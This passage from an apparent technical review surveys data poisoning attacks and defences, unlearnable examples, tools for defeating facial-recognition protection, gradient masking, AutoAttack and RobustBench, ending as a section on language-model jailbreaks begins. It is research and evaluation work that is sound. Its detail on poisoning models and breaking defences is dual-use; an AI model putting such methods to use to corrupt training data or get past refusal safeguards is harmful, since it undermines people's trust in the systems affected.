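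For neural networks, it is unclear how much of the resistance to poisoning comes from limits like these and how much from poor solvers. Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with an attack that overwrites a model's parameters directly. On MNIST, TGDA changed the convolutional network's parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. Direct corruption limited to a 50% change lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Much more harmful parameters therefore exist closer to the clean model, but poisoned data may not be able to produce them at κ = 3%.

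Gradient Canceling takes corrupted parameters as targets and searches for poison that satisfies the cancellation equation. In the reported experiments, it did significantly more damage than earlier indiscriminate attacks on models ranging from logistic regression to residual networks. At least part of the networks' apparent resilience was therefore due to the weakness of the earlier attacks. The threshold can be used to prove that a particular target is unreachable, but a model is safe only if every harmful θ is unreachable.

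## Experiments that combine adversarial training and poisoning

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that if a poisoner can make only small changes to existing training inputs, adversarial training on the poisoned inputs limits the loss on the clean ones. The defender therefore doesn't have to rule out every harmful θ. These attacks, which the paper calls delusive, leave every label correct, so checking the labels doesn't help.

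### An upper bound on the clean loss

Suppose the poisoner replaces a clean input x with x′ = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and leaves its label y alone. The learner sees only x′. But x = x′ − δ, and −δ is exactly as long as δ, so an adversary with budget ε could get from x′ back to x. The worst loss within that budget is therefore at least the loss at x:

max over δ′ with ‖δ′‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x′ + δ′, y) ≥ ℓ(θ; x, y)

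Averaging over the examples shows that the adversarial loss on the poisoned data is at least the ordinary loss on the clean data. This holds for every θ, so a learner that lowers the adversarial loss on the poisoned data also lowers an upper bound on the clean loss, without seeing a clean input.

Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions, using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest r for which we can turn one distribution into another without moving any example farther than r. Changing a label counts as an infinite move. The distance is the same in both directions, so if the poisoned distribution is within ε of the clean one, the clean one lies in the ball of radius ε around the poisoned one. The adversarial loss on the poisoned distribution equals the highest ordinary loss in that ball, so it is at least the ordinary loss on the clean distribution.

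The bound is only useful if the learner can make it small. A point within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x, so the adversarial loss on the poisoned data is at most the adversarial loss on the clean data at twice the budget. If training finds the best θ, the clean training loss can't exceed the lowest adversarial loss that any θ reaches on clean data with a budget of 2ε. This guarantee is weak for CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255, because PGD training at 16/255 gave a robust accuracy of only 32% in Khanduri and colleagues' tests.

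### When the protection carries over

The proof pairs every clean input with a poisoned input that has the same label and lies within the learner's budget, so it doesn't cover inserted points, which have no clean counterpart. The clean examples are still in the training set, so their total loss can't exceed the total adversarial loss. But the same is true of ordinary training, and an attacker can keep the total high by inserting points that contradict the clean ones. MaxUp, the crude form of adversarial training that Lu, Kamath and Yu tested, gave almost no protection against inserted images.

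If the poisoner changes a label, adversarial training increases the harm, because it teaches the model the wrong label for the whole region around the input. If the poisoner's budget is larger than the learner's, or uses a different norm, the clean input may lie outside the region that the learner searches. The search must also find a high enough loss, because the loss at a poor local maximum may be lower than the loss at the clean input.

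The theorem applies to clean accuracy, not robust accuracy. Robustness to test-time perturbations of size r around clean inputs requires a training budget of ε + r, because a perturbed clean input can be that far from its poisoned version. The bound also averages over training examples, so accuracy on new inputs still depends on how well the model generalises, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments cover six attacks that perturb every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy (%) on clean test images.

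| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 85.18 |
| Noise from a second network trained to do damage (L2C) | 15.76 | 82.84 |
| Noise that makes a clean model predict a chosen wrong class | 15.70 | 84.18 |
| Noise that makes a clean model more confident in the right class | 61.35 | 86.74 |
| One shared pattern per class, pointing to a wrong class | 9.40 | 86.37 |
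| One shared pattern per class, pointing to the right class | 13.58 | 83.18 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12 | 84.57 |

PGD training on poisoned data reaches nearly the same accuracy as PGD training on clean data, which is far more than the theory guarantees. When the data are clean, however, it is more than nine points less accurate than standard training. The figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two between attacks may be noise. Training on randomly perturbed images is not an adequate substitute, since it raised accuracy by at most two points against five of the attacks and by about 17 against the random patterns.

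The random patterns took about six seconds to make, while L2C took about five days. A network evidently relies more on a faint pattern that predicts the label perfectly than on the objects in the photographs.

The learner can also do better with a smaller training budget than the theorem requires. With a Euclidean poison budget of 0.5, the best training budgets were between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. The shape of the region of permitted perturbations matters too. In one dataset, each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck, and ordinary networks rely only on the digit. When Tao and colleagues randomised the digits at test time, a network trained with the same small budget for every pixel got 51.6% right, no better than guessing. A network trained against an adversary that could change the digit completely but not the photograph got 91.2%.

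### Simulated poisoning inside the training loop

A bound on average loss offers little protection to the single test image in a targeted attack. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, therefore replaced the test-time attack in adversarial training with a poisoning attack. For each batch, the learner does the following:

1. It splits the batch at random into a poison group and a target group. In the main tests, each example had a 75% chance of joining the poison group.
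2. It picks the most common label in the poison group as the wrong label for the targets.
3. It perturbs the poison group with five steps of a known targeted attack, such as gradient matching, computed on the current model.
4. It trains the model on both groups with their original labels.

The simulated poisoner responds to the current θ, so the learner moves first in the training loop, even though the real poisoner acted before training began. The learner doesn't know the real target, so the simulated attacks use random targets.

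The table shows how often attacks on a ResNet-18 succeeded on CIFAR-10, with and without this defence. In fine-tuning, the victim starts from a trained network and adjusts all its layers.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers, by fine-tuning | 80% | 0% |
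| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
| Convex Polytope | Last layer only | 90% | 40% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% |

Bullseye Polytope, Poison Frogs and Convex Polytope perturb training images so that the network represents them much as it represents the target. In most tests, the attacker adapted to the defence by preparing the poison on a model trained with it. The MetaPoison images, however, came ready-made from the earlier project, so they could not be adapted to the defence. The samples are also small, and zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

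Against gradient matching, simulated poisoning lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to more than four hours. Ordinary adversarial training reduces accuracy more. When the attack was Bullseye Polytope and the victim trained only the last layer, adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 cut the attack's success rate to 5% but lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8%. Simulated poisoning cut the success rate to 10% and kept accuracy at 88.6%. Two filters that remove suspicious images did better than either method, with no successful attacks and accuracy above 91%, although Geiping and colleagues had given one of them the number of poisoned images. The researchers concede that this setting favours filters, because the poisoned images cluster around the target.

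The simulated attack has to resemble the real one. Against a backdoor whose trigger was a small Firefox logo, training on patches of random noise reduced the attack's success rate only from 79.7% to 66.1%, while training on patches cut from other training images reduced it to 25.6%. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours and had no effect on the success rate. No theorem like Tao and colleagues' supports this defence, so the evidence for it covers only the attacks tested.

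### Unlearnable examples

Some researchers use poisoning to protect data. The owner of some photographs adds faint noise before publishing them, so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a useless model. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, a different team from the one behind MetaPoison, compute this noise by making the training loss small:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ min over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

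The formula is the same as for adversarial training, except that the inner maximum is changed to a minimum. The idea is that the model has nothing to learn from an example with almost no loss.

Both players minimise the same function, so there is no conflict and the order of moves doesn't affect the result. The formula also omits the owner's real aim, a high loss on clean test images. An exact solution might be useless, because a network that already fits the clean images has a loss of about zero without any noise. Huang and colleagues avoid this by limiting the training of θ. They train the network for a few steps, run a version of PGD that lowers the loss instead of raising it, and repeat until the error on the noisy images is small. The noise lowers the loss before the network has learned much from the images themselves.

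On CIFAR-10, this noise lowered a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.8% to 19.9%. Noise computed with a ResNet-18 also worked against three other types of network. But it did little harm when the network also had clean images to train on. A network trained on 80% noisy and 20% clean images reached 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for one trained on the clean images alone. The network learned almost nothing from the noisy images, which may be enough for an owner who only wants to make their own photographs useless for training.

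Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, made the loss large instead:

max over δ₁, …, δₙ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ℓ(θ_clean; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ_clean denotes the fixed parameters of a network already trained on clean data. The owner makes an adversarial example from each training image with 250 steps of PGD and publishes it with the original label. This replaces the bilevel problem with an ordinary test-time attack. Training on these images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 36.6%, or to 1.45% when the attack moved every image of a class towards the same wrong class.

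Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise, but found that it didn't stop a network from learning when each image had its own noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the number of search steps, which was 20 in the failed test and 250 in the successful one. That is plausible, since Tao and colleagues succeeded with 100 steps. But Tao's group also gave each class a fixed wrong class to move towards, and Fowl and colleagues allowed for data augmentation when they made their noise, so the number of steps may not be the whole explanation.

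### Why opposite objectives both work

A model loses accuracy if the noise makes it rely on weak features too much or in the wrong direction. Tao and colleagues analyse inputs with one strong feature, centred at the label y = ±1, and many weak ones, centred at ηy for a small η. If η = 0.01, there are 10,000 weak features, and every feature varies randomly around its centre with a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier for the clean data adds up the evidence from all the features and is right 92.1% of the time.

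An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can move the weak features' centres from 0.01y to −0.01y, which raises the loss of the clean classifier. A learner trained on the poisoned data treats every weak feature as evidence for the wrong class, and its accuracy on clean data falls to 50%. The attacker can instead move the centres to 0.03y, which lowers the clean classifier's loss. The learner then gives the weak features three times the correct weight, and its accuracy falls to 89.7%.

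Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 helps in both cases. After the first attack, the best robust classifier ignores the weak features and has an accuracy of 84.1%. After the second, it subtracts 0.02 from the apparent strength of each feature. This leaves the weak features at their true strength of 0.01, and accuracy returns to 92.1%.

Fowl and colleagues found evidence for the first mechanism in real networks. The victim fitted its poisoned training images almost perfectly but classified only 6.2% of the clean originals correctly. If the attack had moved dogs towards cats, the victim classified clean cats as dogs. When they relabelled each poisoned image with the class that a network trained on clean data assigned to it, the accuracy of a new network rose from 6.25% to 75.7%. The noise therefore contained information about the classes, but it was attached to the wrong labels. A learner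 can't use this relabelling as a defence, because finding the new labels requires a network trained on the clean data.

The second mechanism is too weak in the Gaussian example to explain Huang and colleagues' results. They develop their noise together with a half-trained network, so it can add patterns that are easier to learn than anything in the photographs, rather than just strengthen existing features. The success of the random patterns in Tao and colleagues' tests fits this explanation.

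### Min-min-max noise

Both kinds of noise are small, so adversarial training removes most of their effect. It brought accuracy back up to about 79% in Huang and colleagues' test and to 83.0% in Fowl and colleagues' test, where none of the other six defences got above 25%.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), by Fu and colleagues, traces the failure of error-minimising noise to a mismatch in the losses. The noise makes the ordinary training loss small, but an adversary can still find perturbations of the noisy images that raise it, so a learner that trains adversarially still has something to learn. Fu and colleagues therefore minimise the adversarial loss:

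min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ min over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of max over ‖δ′ᵢ‖ ≤ ε′ of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ + δ′ᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The innermost loop simulates the future learner's adversary: it holds the model and the protective noise δ fixed and searches for the extra perturbation δ′ that raises the loss most. The middle loop adjusts δ to make this worst-case loss small. The outer loop then trains θ on the doubly perturbed images, so the owner's substitute model undergoes adversarial training while the noise is being optimized. The owner uses the trained model to generate the noise for publication.

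This protection requires ε to be larger than ε′. If the noise shifts a feature by ε, an adversary can undo ε′ of that shift, leaving a shortcut of at most ε − ε′. But in practice, according to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), Fu and colleagues' method and a later one, SEM, work only if the learner's budget is less than half the poison budget. The learner can therefore defeat noise of size 8/255 with a training budget somewhat above 4/255. On clean CIFAR-10 data, training with a budget of 4/255 lowers accuracy from 94.5% to 89.8%, about half the drop caused by training at 8/255.

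### Poison aimed at adversarial training

The title of *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) also raises the possibility that an attacker could try to exploit adversarial training itself. The bound does not rule this out, because the attacker may be able to stop the learner from making the adversarial loss small.

For example, suppose a negative example lies at −1.5, a positive one lies at 1.5, and both players have a budget of 1. The poisoner moves the examples to −0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary training still puts the boundary at 0 and classifies both clean inputs correctly. A learner that trains adversarially has to classify every point from −1.5 to 0.5 as negative and every point from −0.5 to 1.5 as positive, which is impossible because the intervals overlap. A linear classifier does best by setting its weight to 0, which makes its output the same for every input.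 The theorem still holds, because the clean loss and its upper bound are both log 2. If both budgets are 0.4, the intervals don't overlap and the learner finds the right boundary.

Wen and colleagues' EntF (2023) applies a similar idea to images. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), one version pushes each image away from the centre of its own class in a network's internal representation, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. Both make the classes share features. The survey presents this as a challenge to the consensus that poison can hardly harm a learner whose budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. But *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that EntF fails against ordinary training and against adversarial training with small budgets, just as the poison does in the example. A learner that tries several budgets and checks each model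 on trusted clean images could therefore avoid the harm. The same paper claims that its own method, MI-UE, works against both small and large budgets, in which case trying several budgets would not help.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to raise the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. Adversarial training on data with its noise reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points lower than training on the original data. That baseline seems to use ordinary training, in which case part of the drop comes from adversarial training itself rather than the noise. The approach is also limited because people can still recognise the images if the noise is imperceptible, so a classifier with a low error must exist, even if current training methods don't find it.

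The survey also describes GUE, a generator that treats the owner and the learner as players in a game and computes the noise by solving for an equilibrium. This accounts for the learner's response, which Fowl and colleagues' shortcut left out. But the solution depends on which learner the owner models, and the owner can't control which learner is actually trained on the data.

### Data released once

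Someone who publishes a photograph can't change the protective noise in it after a company has copied it, but the company can keep changing how it trains. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this asymmetry defeats any such protection. They replace the usual game, in which each side moves once, with a game played in rounds. In each round, users publish new photographs and the company may train on everything collected so far. If the company finds a method that resists the old noise, it can use the old photographs and ignore the new ones, because faces change slowly.

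"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested two tools that perturb photographs to prevent facial recognition, LowKey and Fawkes, the second of which had been downloaded more than 500,000 times. Against a standard recognition model, the tools raised the error rate for a protected user from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The trainer then ran public photographs of other people through the same tools and taught the model to represent the original and perturbed versions alike. After this training, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This is easier than adversarial training because the noise is already fixed and doesn't change with the model's parameters θ.

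A trainer could also succeed by waiting. The April 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. Users of the original version couldn't regain protection by upgrading, because the targeted model's error rate was only 6% when half of a user's photographs carried the old noise and half the new.

Secret randomness might address part of this criticism. If each user's noise depended on a secret key, a trainer might not be able to learn to resist it by running the public tool on other faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest this design themselves, but they call it an open problem and point out that the trainer could still wait for better models.

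Another reply is that protection can be worthwhile if it forces unauthorised trainers to accept a less accurate model. Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet from 76.1% to 47.9%. For faces, however, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by using the most accurate model first and a robust one only when the first model's confidence was low. This kept accuracy on clean photographs at least as high as that of the best single model.

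The case against one-time protection is strongest for faces, because they stay recognisable for years, but noise that works for a year may be enough to protect data that lose their value quickly.

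## Re-testing of published defences and attacks

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried to defeat protective tools that others had published. Re-tests like this are a separate kind of evidence, because the researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attack used to test it. If that attack is weak, the defence looks strong, and the mistake may not show in their own results.

A search for adversarial examples can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Adding another attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

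Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean test inputs correctly. Attack A fools it on 30 of those 90, giving an estimated robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B fools it on only 25, giving an estimate of 65%. But 10 of B's 25 successes are on inputs where A failed, so together the attacks fool the model on 40 inputs. An attacker can use whichever attack works on each input, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. Including the weaker attack B therefore lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%.

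*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard and library of robust image classifiers, includes a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained network classified 46 of them correctly without an attack. Its robust accuracy was 58% against a simple PGD attack and 54% against a better version of PGD. Running the better version again with a different loss fooled the network on one more image, which lowered its robust accuracy to 52%.

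### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can disrupt the attacker's search for adversarial perturbations without removing them, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a model rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. A change of 0.1 still alters the rounded value. The attacker can find a useful perturbation of that size by computing the gradient as if the model didn't round, then testing the result on the real model.

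Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made this problem widely known in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In Raina and colleagues' summary, the masking can come from shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, or gradients that explode or vanish. Rounding shatters the gradient. Randomly resizing each image makes the gradients stochastic, so a step that helps the attacker on one random draw may be useless on the next, but the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Gradients can explode or vanish when a defence runs a long computation on the input, such as an optimisation loop that tries to clean it.

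A natural way to test a defence is with an adaptive attack, which is designed against that defence. Suppose a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack designed only to fool the classifier may produce images that the detector rejects, so the defence seems to work. An adaptive attacker looks for images that fool the classifier and keep the detector's score below the rejection threshold.

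By 2020, many researchers were already trying to evaluate their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) re-tested some of these defences and still broke many of them with new attacks. An adaptive evaluation is only as good as the attack its designers think of, and developers may not look hard for the weakest part of a defence they have just built. Adaptive attacks also take a lot of time, and results for different defences are hard to compare because each defence faces a different attack.

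### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) took the opposite approach with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run without tuning. It has four components:

- Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a ratio of differences between class scores.
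- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. At each step it approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack is weaker than APGD on most models, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, but AutoAttack includes it for diversity. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

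The ratio loss guards against another failure, in which cross-entropy becomes almost flat because the model is very confident, and its gradient can round to zero. The ratio is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, it is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model far more confident but leaves the ratio at 3/4.

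Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a large number of published models and found lower robust accuracy than reported for almost all of them, according to the abstract of *RobustBench*. On RobustBench's late-2020 leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, four defences from 2019 and 2020 had robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, although they classified 89–94% of clean images correctly. Another defence kept only the largest activations in each layer, so the network's output jumped whenever their ranking changed. Its robust accuracy was 18.5%.

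PGD training held up much better. Mądry and colleagues had measured a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with their strongest 2017 test, and the leaderboard lists 44.04% for a network from the same paper. Three years of stronger attacks therefore lowered the original defence's measured robust accuracy by less than two points, while several newer defences lost nearly all of theirs.

A fixed attack can still miss errors. For five models on the 2020 leaderboard, the attack in the original paper was stronger than AutoAttack, but only by 0.01 to 0.06 points. BETA, the targeted attack described earlier, also came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine networks. This close agreement is reassuring, although all the attacks could share a weakness.

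The searches may stop too soon. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran APGD and FAB for longer than usual on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a 100-class version of ImageNet. The searches often found their best result only after AutoAttack's default step limit, and even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too low. This doesn't tell us how much robust accuracy would fall, since a longer search may only raise the loss on an image the model already gets wrong.

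### Extreme confidence as false robustness

DDi lost most of its apparent robustness on film reviews once the attacker calibrated the model's confidence. Raina and colleagues (2024) also produced the illusion without any adversarial training, by changing a single number in a finished model. This number is the temperature T, which controls how a model turns its class scores s into probabilities:

probability of class c = exp(s_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

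Lowering the softmax temperature T makes the model more confident but never changes which class ranks first. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 4 points, until a word replacement reduces that lead to 3. At T = 1, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.982 to 0.953, which shows that the replacement helped the attack. At T = 0.1, both probabilities round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the attack has no difference to use in choosing which word to replace next.

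The table shows the accuracy (%) of the language model DeBERTa on film reviews under PWWS, an attack that replaces words. For calibration, the attacker chooses the T that best fits a labelled validation set. The attacker then uses the adjusted copy to search for adversarial examples and tries them on the original model.

| Model | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.4 | – |
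| The same model, made overconfident | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| PGD training with rescaled gradients | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| The ordinary model, made underconfident | 25.2 | 27.6 |

The overconfident copy makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so its 39-point gain must be false. PGD training with rescaled gradients also produced no real gain, since ordinary PGD training scored 26.7%.

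Calibration failed on the underconfident copy of the model. For such cases, Raina and colleagues search directly for the temperature at which an attack on validation examples does the most damage. Using that temperature reduced the copy's accuracy to 20.9%. The search takes much longer than calibration, and a company that offers the model online might notice the many similar queries.

Training at a high temperature, by contrast, produced some robustness that remained after calibration, because it makes the model separate the scores of different classes more widely. With T = 200, accuracy under attack after calibration rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. These results are for text classifiers. Image evaluations already have some protection if they use AutoAttack, because its ratio loss stays the same when a change in temperature multiplies all the scores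 by the same number.

### RobustBench scores in 2026

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts entry to models that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to their inputs, give deterministic outputs, and don't run an optimisation loop on the input. These rules exclude the main sources of gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks and want the leaderboard to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

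A copy of the model list that RobustBench published, dated September 2025, has these leaders:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Maximum, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

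The first model comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it as first on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet leader in the 2025 copy is a vision transformer trained with MIMIR, though its position may have changed since then. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two robust accuracies aren't directly comparable.

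Much of the progress since 2017 seems to have come from more data and larger networks. In 2020, extra training data raised the robust accuracy of one type of network on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 65.87%. The larger of two later models by Wang and colleagues scores 70.69%, and the smaller scores 67.31%. According to a copy of the leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the larger model also trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. The bilevel solvers discussed earlier improved on the closest competing methods by about half a percentage point.

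A small change in the test can also add about half a point. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* evaluated models on a quarter of the test images with three of AutoAttack's four components, and its figures were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. On ImageNet, the first two models are 0.12 points apart, or six images in a test of 5,000.

There is also direct evidence that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of some of the highest-ranked models. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by removing small deviations of its internal values from their averages. The MeanSparse paper first reported an AutoAttack accuracy of 72.08% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.07% for the unmodified network. The 2025 list gives the modified network only 68.94%, presumably because someone found a stronger attack. All six MeanSparse models on the list now score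 below the networks they modify. Removing small deviations makes the function flat around the average, so gradient masking could explain the original gain.

Carlini's older copy of the leaderboard has a column for warnings that AutoAttack may be unreliable. One model's score of 64.20% comes from combining AutoAttack with perturbations transferred from another network. The top two models in that copy have no warning, and their best known accuracies match their AutoAttack accuracies.

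A high score applies only to the stated norm and budget. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across the kinds of corruption in that dataset. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* recommends measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, because accuracy at one budget doesn't show whether the model fails at 1/255 or only at 7/255.

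### Re-tests of poisoning

A poisoning attack can succeed in a paper's experiment, but the result is misleading if the victim model was trained in a way that few real learners are. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) compared published attacks under the same conditions and found that many depended on their original experimental setup for their success.

A poisoning attack can succeed against a victim that trains only its last layer but fail against one that trains the whole network. Suppose the earlier layers of a network reduce every image (x₁, x₂) to the single feature x₁ + x₂. The target image is (2, 0) and belongs to class A. The attacker alters an image of class B to (0, 2). Both images now have a feature value of 2, so the last layer must give them the same class, and a victim that learns to put the poisoned image in class B also puts the target there. A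 victim that trains the whole network can instead learn the feature x₁ − x₂, which is 2 for the target and −2 for the poisoned image, and classify both correctly.

An attack's success also depends on other details of training. Gradient matching, for example, was much less successful when the attacker ignored the victim's data augmentation. A fair comparison of two attacks therefore requires the same victim, training procedure, targets, poison fraction and perturbation budget for both.

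Test-time attacks can be overrated in the same way. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares a perturbation on substitute models and hopes it also fools the target model. *TransferBench* compared such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including settings with robust target models. Existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings. Refining the perturbation by querying the target model brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims.

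Poisoning defences fail re-tests for the same reason as test-time defences. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that defences that remove outliers before training fail against attacks that anticipate them.

Suppose the averaging learner removes every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and computes the mean and standard deviation on the contaminated data. With 19 clean zeros and one poisoned 10, the poisoned value is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the filter removes it and the defence looks perfect. With three poisoned 10s, the mean rises to 1.36 and the standard deviation to 3.43. Each 10 is then only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the filter keeps all three. In this example, the filter keeps identical poisoned values, however extreme, once they make up more than a tenth of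 the data.

A fixed filter avoids this problem, but an attacker can still supply values just inside its limits. If the learner accepts only values between −2 and 2, it rejects an attacker's two 10s, and a test using only that attack would measure no damage. An attacker who knows the rule can supply two 2s instead, which, with eight clean zeros, moves the estimate to 0.4.

### Certificates

A certificate bounds the worst-case loss from above, so it avoids the error of a weak search. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* notes that methods based on such bounds underestimate robust accuracy, whereas attacks overestimate it. If attacks fail on 50 of 100 inputs and a certificate proves that 35 are safe, the true robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%. Each of the other 15 inputs that withstood the attacks may be safe or may have an undiscovered adversarial example.

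A small network shows where the looseness comes from. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its two ReLU units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The margin is 1.5 minus the sum of their outputs. That sum equals |x|, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and the prediction is safe. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method allows for a sum of 2 and a margin of −0.5, and can't certify the input. Treating positive and negative x as separate cases gives the right answer, but a large network has too many cases to check.

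Randomised smoothing (Cohen et al., 2019) adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class, without needing to analyse the network. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p > ½ of all possible noisy copies would get that class, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. RobustBench treats randomness as suspect but mentions this method as an exception because it comes with a proof.

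Certification requires extra computation for every input. If σ = 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies of an input get the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 0.62. With 100,000 copies that all get the same class, the radius is still only about 0.95. More noise would increase the radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

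The certificate also covers only perturbations bounded in its own norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, well above either radius.

For poisoning, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's bound gives the same kind of guarantee for convex models, but only if the attacker can't influence the filter, so it doesn't cover the three-standard-deviation rule.

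## Studies of large language models

A robustness certificate for an image covers every perturbation below a stated size. Changes to a language model's prompt have no comparable measure of size, because a one-word change can reverse a request's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers have therefore had to redefine both the attacker's options and the loss.

### Attacks made of words

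A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability f(y | x), which depends on θ. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway.

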